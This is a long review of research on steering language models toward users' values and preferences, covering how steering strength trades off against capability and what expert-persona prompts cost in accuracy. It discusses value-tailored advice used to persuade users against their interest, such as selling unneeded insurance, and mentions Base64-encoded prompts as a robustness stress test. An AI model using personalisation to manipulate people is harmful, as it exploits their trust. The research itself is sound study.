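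To isolate a value, Mittal and colleagues gave the model the same scenario under two prompts, one listing every relevant value and the other omitting the target value. They kept a pair of responses only if a judge model found that the first followed the target value and the second didn't. The average size of the similarities between vectors fell to about 0.1 on two models and 0.45 on the third. Some of this fall may be noise, because unstable vectors tend to look unrelated. Only 384 to 803 pairs per model passed the checks, or roughly 18 to 38 per value, and Braun's results suggest that so few pairs give unstable vectors.

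The separated vectors did not control values independently. On two models, steering toward a value lowered compliance with it on average. On the third, compliance with the target value rose, but by less than half the average change in compliance with the other values.

Mittal and colleagues had more success when they combined all the vectors into one and added it alongside a prompt listing the relevant values. The share of scenarios in which the model followed every relevant value rose from 67.4 to 69.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, from 72.1 to 75.2 on Mistral-7B and from 60.5 to 72.6 on Phi-3.5-mini. The gains on Qwen and Mistral were not statistically significant, and the gain on Phi disappeared when they steered a different layer. Because every scenario got the same vector, these results provide little evidence of whether the method would work for people with different priorities.

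Value steering may also affect a model mainly when it is undecided. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) steered six models along ten value directions, including curiosity and equality. Steering changed the models' choices between concrete actions, such as searching for treasure or going home safely, but not their judgements of whether an abstract passage was about a given value. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as "stable anchors". They also consider a simpler explanation, that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract passages. By contrast, they had removed the concrete events about which a model was nearly certain.

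### Choosing two values for each question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the most direct test of whether a model can give advice that reflects one person's values. They used answers from 959 people in the United States to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which asks respondents how similar they are to each person it describes. They scored each respondent on 19 values and subtracted that respondent's own average, so a positive score means the person ranks the value above their average. They chose 152 profiles that were as different from one another as possible, eight for each value.

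Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas in which two values from different groups conflict, and checked that both sides were defensible. Such conflicts seem to be rare in ordinary use. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from real chats, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 that asked for personal advice, and 23 of these involved a conflict of values. They didn't count conflicts that emerged later in a conversation.

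Most of a person's values have no bearing on a given question, so the method selects two. A language model rates the relevance r of each value to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The software multiplies this by the user's score u:

s = u · r

It then selects the two values with the highest s. Suppose Ruth asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant.

| Value | Ruth's score, u | Relevance, r | s |
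|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tradition | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caring for people close to her | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wealth | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Stimulation | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The method selects security and caring. It leaves out tradition, which matters more to Ruth than caring does, because tradition has nothing to do with the restaurant. The prompt tells the model that she strongly values security and caring. It also lists up to two relevant values that she ranks below her average, here wealth and stimulation, and tells the model to give them less priority.

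The formula works less well when a question involves only values that the user ranks low. If Ruth has to choose between a well-paid job and an exciting one, both relevant values have negative scores. Applied literally, the formula would select two irrelevant values, because they score zero, which is higher. If the software considers only relevant values, the prompt will wrongly describe Ruth as strongly valuing money and excitement.

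### What selection and steering added

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested prompts, steering vectors and LoRA adapters. They made one vector and one adapter per value, so all users share them and only the selection differs between users. For steering, they added the vectors for the two selected values at neighbouring layers in the middle of the model.

The researchers paired each of the 152 profiles with 132 dilemmas held out of training. One judge model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, and they calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores for the relevant values. A reply that swapped the user's top two of four values but ranked the rest correctly would have a correlation of 0.8. Another judge rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning supported the recommendation.

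| Method | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B | Logic, Llama-3.1-8B | Correlation, Qwen3-8B | Logic, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.131 | 3.995 | 0.096 | 4.074 |
| Demographics in prompt | 0.133 | 3.953 | 0.083 | 4.010 |
| Full value profile in prompt | 0.292 | 3.637 | 0.399 | 2.903 |
| Selected values in prompt | 0.372 | 3.811 | 0.541 | 3.488 |
| Steering alone | 0.336 | 3.460 | 0.343 | 3.239 |
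| Steering and selected values in prompt | 0.478 | 3.163 | 0.543 | 2.744 |
| Adapter alone | 0.377 | 3.699 | 0.249 | 3.982 |
| Adapter and selected values in prompt | 0.522 | 3.410 | 0.593 | 3.301 |

Knowing a user's own answers made a difference, but knowing their age, gender, ethnicity and politics made almost none. The short prompt with selected values beat the full profile on both measures. It also had a higher correlation on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 0.354 compared with 0.214 for the full profile.

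Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the gain to selecting relevant values. Their follow-up test suggests that it is just as important to tell the model what the person would sacrifice, for example that Ruth would give up money for security. When they removed the list of low-priority values from the prompt, the correlation on Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as with the full profile.

The case for steering is weaker. On Llama, steering alone did worse than the prompt on both measures. Adding it to the prompt raised the correlation by 0.106 but lowered the logic score by 0.65 points. On Qwen, adding it raised the correlation by only 0.002 and took the logic score below 3, which the scale defines as adequate. The researchers had tuned steering less carefully for Qwen, so better settings might help. When each was combined with the prompt, the adapter beat steering on both measures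 in both models.

One dilemma gives an example of lower logic. Someone is offered a six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors, but older neighbours rely on her to coordinate medication deliveries, and her sister has newborn twins. The user's profile puts achievement and self-direction first. Without the profile, the model recommended staying at home, but every method that used her values favoured the residency. The reply from steering with the prompt did not mention the neighbours or the twins. It also warned that "staying with the residency" might mean missing the chance to create something impactful, but then recommended the residency.

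### Why self-enhancement scored lowest

Replies matched users worst when the user's top value was a self-enhancement value. For people who put power over others first, the correlation on Llama was −0.04 without personal information and 0.34 with both steering and the prompt, compared with 0.24 and 0.57 for people who put protecting nature first.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement is the hardest group to steer, probably because developers train models to be cautious and considerate. The explanation is plausible, but "hardest to steer" isn't quite right, because personalisation raised the correlation by 0.38 for users who value power and by 0.33 for the other group. The same method served users who value power less well because their correlation was lower to begin with and remained lower afterwards.

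Logic scores were also lower for values with a personal focus, which include self-enhancement. With both steering and the prompt, the score fell to 2.78 on Llama. The researchers suspect that the judge model penalises selfish advice even when the argument is sound.

### What people confirmed

Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate, on a six-point scale, how strongly replies expressed particular values. Some replies were generated without personal information, and others with a prompt that included selected values. The selected values scored 4.44 without personal information and 4.62 with the prompt, a rise of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings of other values hardly changed. This is good evidence that the prompt affects the intended values, but the effect is small.

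Han and colleagues found that prompting for a value makes a model repeat words associated with it, which might raise a judge model's scores more than a person's. People's ratings did correlate with the judge's, at 0.48, which helps answer this objection to the automatic scores.

Another 52 people rated the replies for logic. Replies without personal information scored 4.10, those with selected values in the prompt scored 4.04, and those that also used an adapter scored 3.88. The judge gave the replies with an adapter only 3.41, so it may score strongly personalised replies too low. But agreement was low throughout. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, it was 0.21 between the judge and a person, and 0.10 between two people.

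Neither group rated any steered replies, so the human ratings support only the prompt and, for logic, the adapter. The researchers also did not ask the raters whether the advice suited their own values, because people might favour a reply for other reasons, such as its tone.

### The risk of persuasion

Advice that appeals to a person's values is probably more persuasive to them, even when it benefits someone else. An insurer that knew Ruth puts security first could use the same method to sell her cover she doesn't need. Poole and Jahanbakhsh raise this risk and argue that no change to the method can remove it, because the personalisation is what makes the advice persuasive.

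They propose telling users when a reply is tailored to their values, and using a value profile only with informed consent that the user can withdraw. Disclosure would matter a lot in a system like theirs, because they prompt the model not to name the values it is following. Without it, Ruth might mistake a recommendation based on a questionnaire she filled in months ago for neutral advice.

### Budget or luxury

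A preference for cheap or expensive gifts is simpler than a value because it applies to fewer decisions, and the user can easily see whether the model has got it right. Bo and colleagues steered five such preferences, including budget or luxury, touristy or hipster, and suitable for children or adults. For each preference, they had GPT-4o write replies that would please people at either end. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of replies apart from a model's activations, and used the classifier's coefficients as the steering vector.

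Bo and colleagues tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters. The replies changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength α within a moderate range, which differed between models. When asked for camping supplies, a model steered toward luxury suggested a "safari-style tent with a large canopy". If the request also mentioned a budget, the model kept to it but still recommended a fairly comfortable tent. The researchers consider it sensible to use steering for a user's general taste and the prompt to adjust it for one request. When prompts were combined with steering for cost, however, the prompts had a significant effect on only the largest model.

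Fourteen people then used that model to plan trips and meals and to choose gifts and restaurants. They first rated their own preferences, and then tried an unsteered chatbot and three steered ones:

- SELECT had a slider from −100 to 100.
- CALIBRATE showed two replies, one steered to each extreme, and asked which was better. If the user slightly preferred luxury, the budget setting moved from −100 to 0. If she then slightly preferred 0 to 100, the luxury setting moved to 50. After two or three rounds, the software used the average of the two settings, in this case 25.
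- LEARN estimated the strength from the user's messages, updated it after each one and displayed the result.

| Chatbot | Strength on the correct side | Average error in strength | Correlation of strength with replies | Correlation of stated preference with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 86% | 27.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| CALIBRATE | 86% | 41.4 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| LEARN | 57% | 50.1 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
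| Unsteered | – | – | – | 0.03 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that steered chatbots matched people's preferences better than chatbots that used prompting alone. The results for SELECT support this, since people set the slider fairly accurately and the replies followed it. CALIBRATE had the best match with stated preferences, but its replies were unrelated to the steering strength, so steering can't explain the match. People's own messages may have produced it instead. One participant's calibration put him at −75, well toward the budget end, but he then asked for diamond studs and designer brands. The correlations also treat each message as a separate observation, although only 14 people took part.

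The participants' ratings are less favourable to steering than the paper suggests. People rated SELECT about the same as the unsteered chatbot, and only CALIBRATE scored significantly higher for satisfaction. The difference is larger when the researchers compare the unsteered chatbot with each person's favourite of the other three, but picking the highest of three ratings would produce a difference even if all the chatbots were equally good.

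### Who should set the dial

The study gives some reason to let users set the strength themselves. LEARN chose the correct side for 8 of 14 people, barely better than chance. A better algorithm would make fewer mistakes, but users would still want to correct the rest. One participant said that if a chatbot made a false inference, "I would want to be able to stop that in its tracks". Another felt judged when LEARN displayed a preference she didn't recognise.

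On the other hand, asking people for a number is a poor way to find out what they want. Ruth can't tell whether her taste for luxury is a 20 or a 40 without knowing what the model does at each setting. Comparing replies avoids this, and one participant likened it to an eye test. But comparing takes effort, and the preferences it finds may not last, since many participants wanted something different during the task from what they had reported beforehand. Five of the 14 participants liked LEARN best despite its errors, partly because they could talk to it.

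Users find it harder to notice a mistake about their values than one about price. If the model wrongly infers that Ruth likes luxury, she will see the mistake in the cost of the gifts it suggests. But if it wrongly infers that she puts achievement before her family, it will give her a reasonable argument for taking a job abroad, and she may never learn that the argument came from that inference. It is therefore more important for the system to ask about values than about tastes, and to show the user what it has stored.

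Bo and colleagues argue that steering strengths protect privacy because they contain no identifying details. That may be true of a single setting for budget or luxury, but strengths for all 19 values would form a value profile, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh classify as sensitive personal data. Ruth should be able to read and change those numbers, as she could with a profile written in words.

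## How steering strength trades against general capability

Whether the user or the software sets the steering strength, someone has to find out how high it can go before the model's general capability suffers. General capability covers everything the model should still do well, such as answering correctly, reasoning and writing coherently. Logic scores fell when Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered values, and Jumle found only a narrow range of useful strengths for stored preferences.

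### Why α is not comparable

Relative strength, η, is easier to compare across layers and models than α, because it takes account of the lengths of the vector and the residual stream. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length, m, and then divides by the average length of the unsteered residual stream there, r:

η = |α| × m ÷ r

Suppose m is 4 at layers 10 and 28, but the residual stream has a length of 20 at layer 10 and 80 at layer 28. Then α = 1 gives η = 0.20 at layer 10 but only 0.05 at layer 28, where the operator would need α = 4 to reach η = 0.20.

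Steering at the same relative strength can have different effects at different depths. Raj steered four models at seven depths with η fixed at 0.20 and measured how much steering one behaviour changed the probability of six others. The average change was about 0.036 at 42 per cent of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. An operator therefore still has to test what an intervention does, because relative strength measures only its size.

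### Why strong steering does damage

Strong steering may reduce general capability because it produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the activations for ordinary text lie in or near a small region of activation space, called a manifold. The later layers have learned to process activations from this region, so a small step along a steering vector does little harm, but a large one produces activations that these layers process badly.

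To test this, they took pairs of opposite answers to the same request, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They defined preference as the log-odds of one answer over the other, and utility as the log-odds that the model writes either of them. As the steering strength grew, preference rose in a straight line, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions. They fitted the curves with

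preference = (aα + b) × D(α) + c  
utility = b′ × D(α) + c′  
D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² ÷ L)⁻ᵖ

D represents how well the later layers can process the steered activation. It equals 1 at α₀, where the activation is closest to the region, and falls toward 0 on either side. L and p determine how quickly it falls.

The curves fit with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But α₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative steering, so the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and could fit many smooth shapes. The fit shows that capability declines in a regular way, though it doesn't show that leaving the region causes the decline. Xu and colleagues got similar curves when they scaled up LoRA adapters and direct weight changes, so the cause doesn't seem specific to steering.

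A second explanation is that steering draws attention away from the tokens a task depends on. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied query-space steering, which adds a vector r to the queries in the attention computation instead of to the residual stream. If a token has key k and the query has d numbers, its attention score changes from s to

s + λ(r · k) ÷ √d

where λ is the steering strength. Adding the same amount to every token's score would change nothing, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between scores. The trouble comes when r matches some keys better than others.

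In the earlier example of Ruth's profile, when she asked for a recipe, the sentence about meat scored 4 and the other two scored 1 each, so the sentence about meat received 91 per cent of the attention. If steering adds 2 to each of the other two scores, that share falls to 58 per cent. Luo and colleagues found that attention is normally very concentrated. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 per cent of it. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, especially at higher strengths. When a word problem stated the price of a pizza, one steered model produced the answer "the cost of the pizza is not provided".

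Finally, the steering vector may overlap with directions that a task needs. To measure this overlap, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds the small change in activations that would most favour the right answer to a test question over a wrong one. It averages these changes over many questions and takes the absolute cosine similarity between the average and the steering vector. In the paper's case studies, differences in overlap were consistent with one steering method preserving capability where another did not. But there were only three cases, and an absolute value can't distinguish a vector that pushes toward the right answers from one that pushes away from them.

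Raj's measurements suggest that overlap is a poor guide to the size of a side effect. The cosine similarity between two behaviours' vectors had a correlation of 0.29 with the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other. When Raj compared absolute values, the correlation was 0.04.

### What theory predicts as α rises

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out the effect of the steering strength α in a much simplified language model. The model has no attention or layers, each concept is a fixed set of tokens, and it has learned the exact probabilities in its training data. In this model, steering with a difference in means adds αM to each token's logit, where M is large for tokens that are much more probable after texts showing the concept than after the contrasting texts.

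Suppose an informality vector has M = 0 for "Dear", 1 for "Hi" and 2 for "Hey".

| α | "Dear" | "Hi" | "Hey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 1 | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| 2 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 11% | 88% |

As the steering strength α increases, "Hi" becomes more probable at first and then less. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the current probability-weighted average across tokens. This average climbs as steering shifts probability toward tokens with a high M, so eventually only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more probable. The total probability of the target concept also keeps rising, along an S-shaped curve, but at high strengths, beyond the useful range of α, a few words account for nearly all of it.

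Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured damage by the cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. Near α = 0 they found that

increase in loss ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

Here the variance is also weighted by the model's probabilities. In the example, the loss rises by 0.05 at α = 0.5 and by 0.20 at α = 1, so halving a small steering strength cuts the increase in loss by about three quarters.

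Real models also rescale their activations before computing logits, which limits the damage when α is very large. Once αv is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, rescaling leaves little except the direction of v. The loss then levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt. With a "joy" vector at α = 200, for example, the most probable next words included "happiness" and "laughter".

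Results from eleven real language models mostly matched these predictions. The main exception was that the S-shaped curve sometimes broke down when punctuation became the most probable token.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". They assume that the unsteered model already predicts its training text perfectly, so any change must make it worse at predicting that text. But Ruth's emails differ from average training text, and a model that writes them better may well predict web pages slightly worse. A higher loss may indicate damage, but testing what the model can still do is more informative.

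### Choosing α under a limit

An operator can decide in advance the largest loss of accuracy to accept, then steer as strongly as that limit allows. Suppose the operator has a vector for cautious advice and will accept a loss of at most 3 percentage points on each of three tests. The table uses invented results to show, for each test, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

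| α | Gain in cautious answers | Knowledge | Science | Common sense | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.8 | yes |
| 1 | 0.12 | −1.4 | −1.9 | −2.2 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | −2.3 | −2.8 | −3.6 | no |
| 2 | 0.15 | −4.8 | −5.5 | −7.1 | no |

The operator chooses α = 1, the permitted strength with the largest gain. The three figures at α = 1.5 average −2.9, but that strength fails because the limit applies to each test separately. The operator would choose α = 0.5 with a limit of 1 point and α = 1.5 with a limit of 5 points. With no limit, the choice would still be α = 1.5, because the gain is smaller at α = 2.

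The operator must then test the chosen strength on new questions, because the best of several results is partly due to luck. If α = 1 fails this test, trying 0.5 on the same questions would use them to choose the strength, so they would no longer be an independent check.

### The behaviour-capability frontier

Raj applied this procedure to Panickssery and colleagues' method, contrastive activation addition, with the same seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The four models were Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj split each behaviour's questions into three sets: one to make the vector, one to choose the settings and one for the final test.

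For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect, without considering capability. The best layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen. Raj then chose the steering strength α from values between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.5, under limits of 1, 3 and 5 points on the loss in MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene). If no nonzero strength met the limit, Raj left the model unsteered.

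Raj then froze every setting and ran the final tests. A setting passed if the whole confidence interval for the behavioural gain was above zero and the lower bound for every protected test stayed within the limit. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases at each limit.

| Limit | Cases with any steering | Passed both tests | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
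| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Steering changed behaviour much more reliably than it protected capability. It raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the new ones. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 steered cases still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit on every protected test. Including the cases it left unsteered, the procedure found a working setting for only 9 of 56.

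The 1-point result probably makes steering look worse than it is. Suppose steering changes 60 of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval is about 1 point below zero, so this harmless setting would fail the 1-point limit or nearly fail it. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to this kind of uncertainty. Relaxing it to 3 points greatly increases the number of working settings, and relaxing it further to 5 adds only three more.

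Pass rates also differed between models. At the 3-point limit, 12 of 14 cases passed in Qwen and 8 of 14 in Mistral. Mistral did best at the 1-point limit, where four of its five steered cases passed and none of Llama 2's three did.

#### Whether the direction matters

Any large disturbance might change a model's answers, so Raj compared each of the 109 distinct settings with three kinds of control vector:

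- random directions of the same length
- vectors made from the same examples after randomly swapping the "positive" and "negative" labels within pairs
- random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount as the real vector

Average gains with the controls ranged from −0.011 to 0.014, depending on the model and the control. The real vectors averaged 0.124, so the effect clearly comes from the direction of the real vectors. The evidence is weaker for individual settings. Raj drew 20 vectors of each kind per setting, and the real vector outperformed nearly all of the shuffled ones in 72.5 per cent of settings, but in only 53.1 per cent on Llama 3.1. Shuffled vectors may have been the hardest control to beat because they can point partly along the real vector by chance.

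#### What the limit did not protect

The settings chosen under the 3-point limit did more harm to abilities the limit didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 of these problems, so the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average fall is a serious concern. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6 per cent on Wikipedia articles, and it rose more at higher relative strengths, with a correlation of 0.82.

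Multiple-choice results also carried over poorly to open-ended answers. Raj had the models answer 24 open questions per behaviour, and a judge model scored each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

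Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it. On Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 responses were still running after 4,096 tokens when Raj steered against refusal, and 5 of 24 when Raj steered toward hallucination. Raj removed these questions before scoring, so the table leaves out the worst failures. Nobody compared the judge's scores with people's, but responses that run on this long can be identified without a judge. An operator who wants shorter emails for Ruth should therefore test the vector on whole emails.

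### Severe losses from automatic feature steering

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses with Goodfire's Auto Steer tool. A user describes a behaviour, such as "be funny", and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them and sets those features to new values.

The researchers tested 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, asking the models to reason before answering. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence out of 5.

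| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

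Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18 points and the larger one's by 12. The drop depended heavily on the behaviour. The smaller model scored 61 per cent when steered toward concise answers but 25 per cent when steered toward "educational" ones. Some of the drop came from responses without a properly marked answer, which the researchers counted as wrong.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. It did no harm, but it also hardly changed the behaviour, especially on the larger model. They also claim that steering methods face a fundamental trade-off, but results from one method at one strength are not enough to support this. They used the tool's default strength, as an ordinary user would, and acknowledge that a lower one might have preserved more accuracy. Raj's smaller losses on MMLU don't contradict theirs, because Raj rejected any strength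 that lowered the MMLU score too much. Both studies support testing a strength for side effects before an operator relies on it.

### Stress tests at one fixed strength

A steering strength that works on clean test questions may stop working when the prompt changes. FaithSteer-BENCH tests this by fixing one strength for each method and then applying three checks, called "gates". The first is whether steering reliably controls the behaviour, the second is whether the model keeps its scores on four general tests, and the third is whether control survives changes to the prompt. These changes include giving the model a role, rewording the template and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

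Ding and colleagues report a full set of pass-or-fail results for refusal, covering two steering methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the first gate. Contrastive activation addition passed the second gate on all four models, and inference-time intervention passed it on none. Only one combination passed the third gate.

These verdicts are harsher than the underlying scores. On Gemma-7B, for example, inference-time intervention raised accuracy on the refusal questions from 32 to 74 per cent, but it still failed the first gate, which requires a high score, a large improvement and stable results. Ding and colleagues chose each steering strength to maximise control, without limiting the loss of capability, so some failures at the second gate are unsurprising.

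The Base64 results are weak evidence about steering, because a small model may be unable to read the encoded question. On the hallucination questions, encoding the text reduced the average probability of the intended answer in Llama-2-7B from 0.78 to 0.49, about what guessing between two answers would give. The role prompts are a fairer test. On the same questions, a role lowered the probability from 0.78 to 0.67, but on the refusal questions it raised the probability in a larger Llama model from 0.75 to 0.86. A strength tuned for Ruth might therefore be wrong once a developer adds a persona description to the prompt.

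### Ways to reduce the cost

#### Protecting attention

Luo and colleagues propose Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP) to stop steering from drawing attention away from important tokens. They run the model on ordinary tasks and record which tokens get most of the attention in each attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer). They find the main directions in which these tokens' keys differ from other tokens' keys, and remove those directions from the steering vector. They do this only in the 20 per cent of heads where steering is most likely to divert attention.

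Query-space steering works only through attention. When the researchers tried to keep attention patterns unchanged, the steering effect largely disappeared. SKOP therefore still lets the vector redistribute attention among the important tokens.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour score averages a judge's ratings, from 1 to 4, for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and accepting correction. The capability score averages tests of instruction following, science, common sense and school mathematics.

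| Method | Behaviour | Capability | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 59.6% | 75.2% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 2.46 | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Query-space steering | 2.61 | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 55.5% | 66.6% |
| LoRA adapter | 2.29 | 34.2% | 29.0% |

SKOP kept almost all of the steering effect and most of the model's capability. This is good evidence for the attention explanation, because removing the suspected cause prevented most of the damage. The comparison somewhat overstates SKOP's advantage, because Luo and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition at every layer and chose strengths for the largest effect on behaviour. Contrastive activation addition therefore reduced capability far more here than under Raj's limits at a single layer.

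SKOP also helped with long inputs, which matters if Ruth's history is in the prompt. The researchers hid a fact in 16,000 tokens of text and steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks. Without steering, the model found the fact 98 per cent of the time. This fell to 73 per cent with ordinary query-space steering and 88 per cent with SKOP.

SKOP gives up a little steering strength and requires the operator to collect examples of ordinary tasks, though 250 were enough to recover much of the lost capability. It applies only to query-space steering. A vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and the MLP's input together, and Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

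#### Training the vector to preserve capability

Xu and colleagues train a steering vector to make the answer that shows a concept more probable than the opposite answer, while keeping both probable so that the model can still write coherently on the subject. On ten AxBench concepts, their vector had an overall score of 1.65 out of 2 on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, compared with 1.06 for a difference in means and 1.56 for the best other trained vector. On a Qwen model, it beat the best other trained vector by only 0.01. Because their vector needs training, it lacks the main convenience of a difference in means.

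#### Steering only the prompt

An operator can also steer a few tokens of the prompt but not the reply. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, described earlier, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering. The software adds nothing to the reply's own activations, so there are fewer chances to push them too far. But the effect is often weaker, and the software can't strengthen it if the model returns to its usual manner halfway through a long reply.

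#### Steering only below a threshold

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steer a token only if its position along the trait's direction falls below a threshold, much as in activation capping. They set the threshold by training a simple classifier to separate activations that show the trait from those that don't.

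Two ways of correcting tokens below a threshold have been tested: moving them all to the same target, and reflecting them across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the target is 7. A token at 1 moves to 7 under either method. A token at 3.8 also moves to 7 under the fixed target, but only to 4.2 under reflection, so reflection makes only a small change to tokens just below the threshold.

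In one study, researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. Steering every token by a fixed amount restored these traits about as well as the threshold methods did. But it lowered Llama's scores on all three capability tests, while reflection preserved capability best.

The target method reduced Llama's capability when researchers used it to steer the model toward honesty. The activations for neutral requests, such as general-knowledge questions, lay around or below the honesty threshold, so the software corrected text that had nothing wrong with it. A threshold for Ruth's terseness could cause the same problem with her aunt's letter, since an affectionate letter isn't terse and a faithful translation shouldn't be either. The method adds complexity and depends on a threshold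 that separates unwanted text from text that is merely about something else.

### Longer conversations and larger models

Damage can build up over a conversation because the model reads its own earlier replies. Herbster and colleagues tested this in five-turn conversations about honesty and ten-turn conversations about emotional support, with an unsteered copy of the model playing the user. All three methods restored the traits throughout, but with fixed steering, coherence declined over the ten turns and the model repeated itself more, both within and between replies. Reflection caused the least repetition, and in the honesty conversations repetition stayed close to the level of an unsteered honest model. The researchers had chosen strengths that kept single replies coherent, so testing only one reply would not have revealed the decline.

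Most of the evidence on capability comes from models with about 8 billion parameters, and the best models in use are far more capable. The few results from larger models are mixed. Auto Steer reduced capability less in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the small one, but the same default setting may steer the larger model less strongly, and Sprejer and colleagues didn't report relative strengths. Size alone doesn't prevent the loss, since fixed steering still reduced capability in Herbster and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model.

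## What prompts and stored memories cost in accuracy and completeness

Like steering, a prompt changes a model's activations, and it can affect answers that have nothing to do with its purpose. Researchers often treat prompting as the safe alternative to steering, and in tests by Sprejer and colleagues, automatic steering lowered MMLU accuracy but prompting did not.

### Expert personas

Many people tell a model that it is an expert, hoping for better answers. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas, including a maths expert and a "safety monitor", each at three lengths. In one comparison, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 with the shortest expert persona and 66.3 with the longest. But the long safety monitor persona raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 53.2 to 70.9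 per cent.

The table compares three chat models with no persona and with an expert persona matched to each task. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended requests, and a judge model scores the replies out of 10.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
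| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |

Hu and colleagues explain that a model learns facts in its first stage of training, and learns tone, format and refusal later, when developers train it to follow instructions. On this view, a persona strengthens the effects of the later training and weakens the recall of facts. The refusals fit this explanation, but the MT-Bench scores don't, because the expert personas lowered Mistral's scores in all eight categories, including writing and role play, where the explanation predicts a gain.

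Llama's large fall on MMLU probably has another cause as well. Its score on social science questions fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A loss of knowledge alone wouldn't take the score below that level, so the persona may have disrupted how the model gave its answers.

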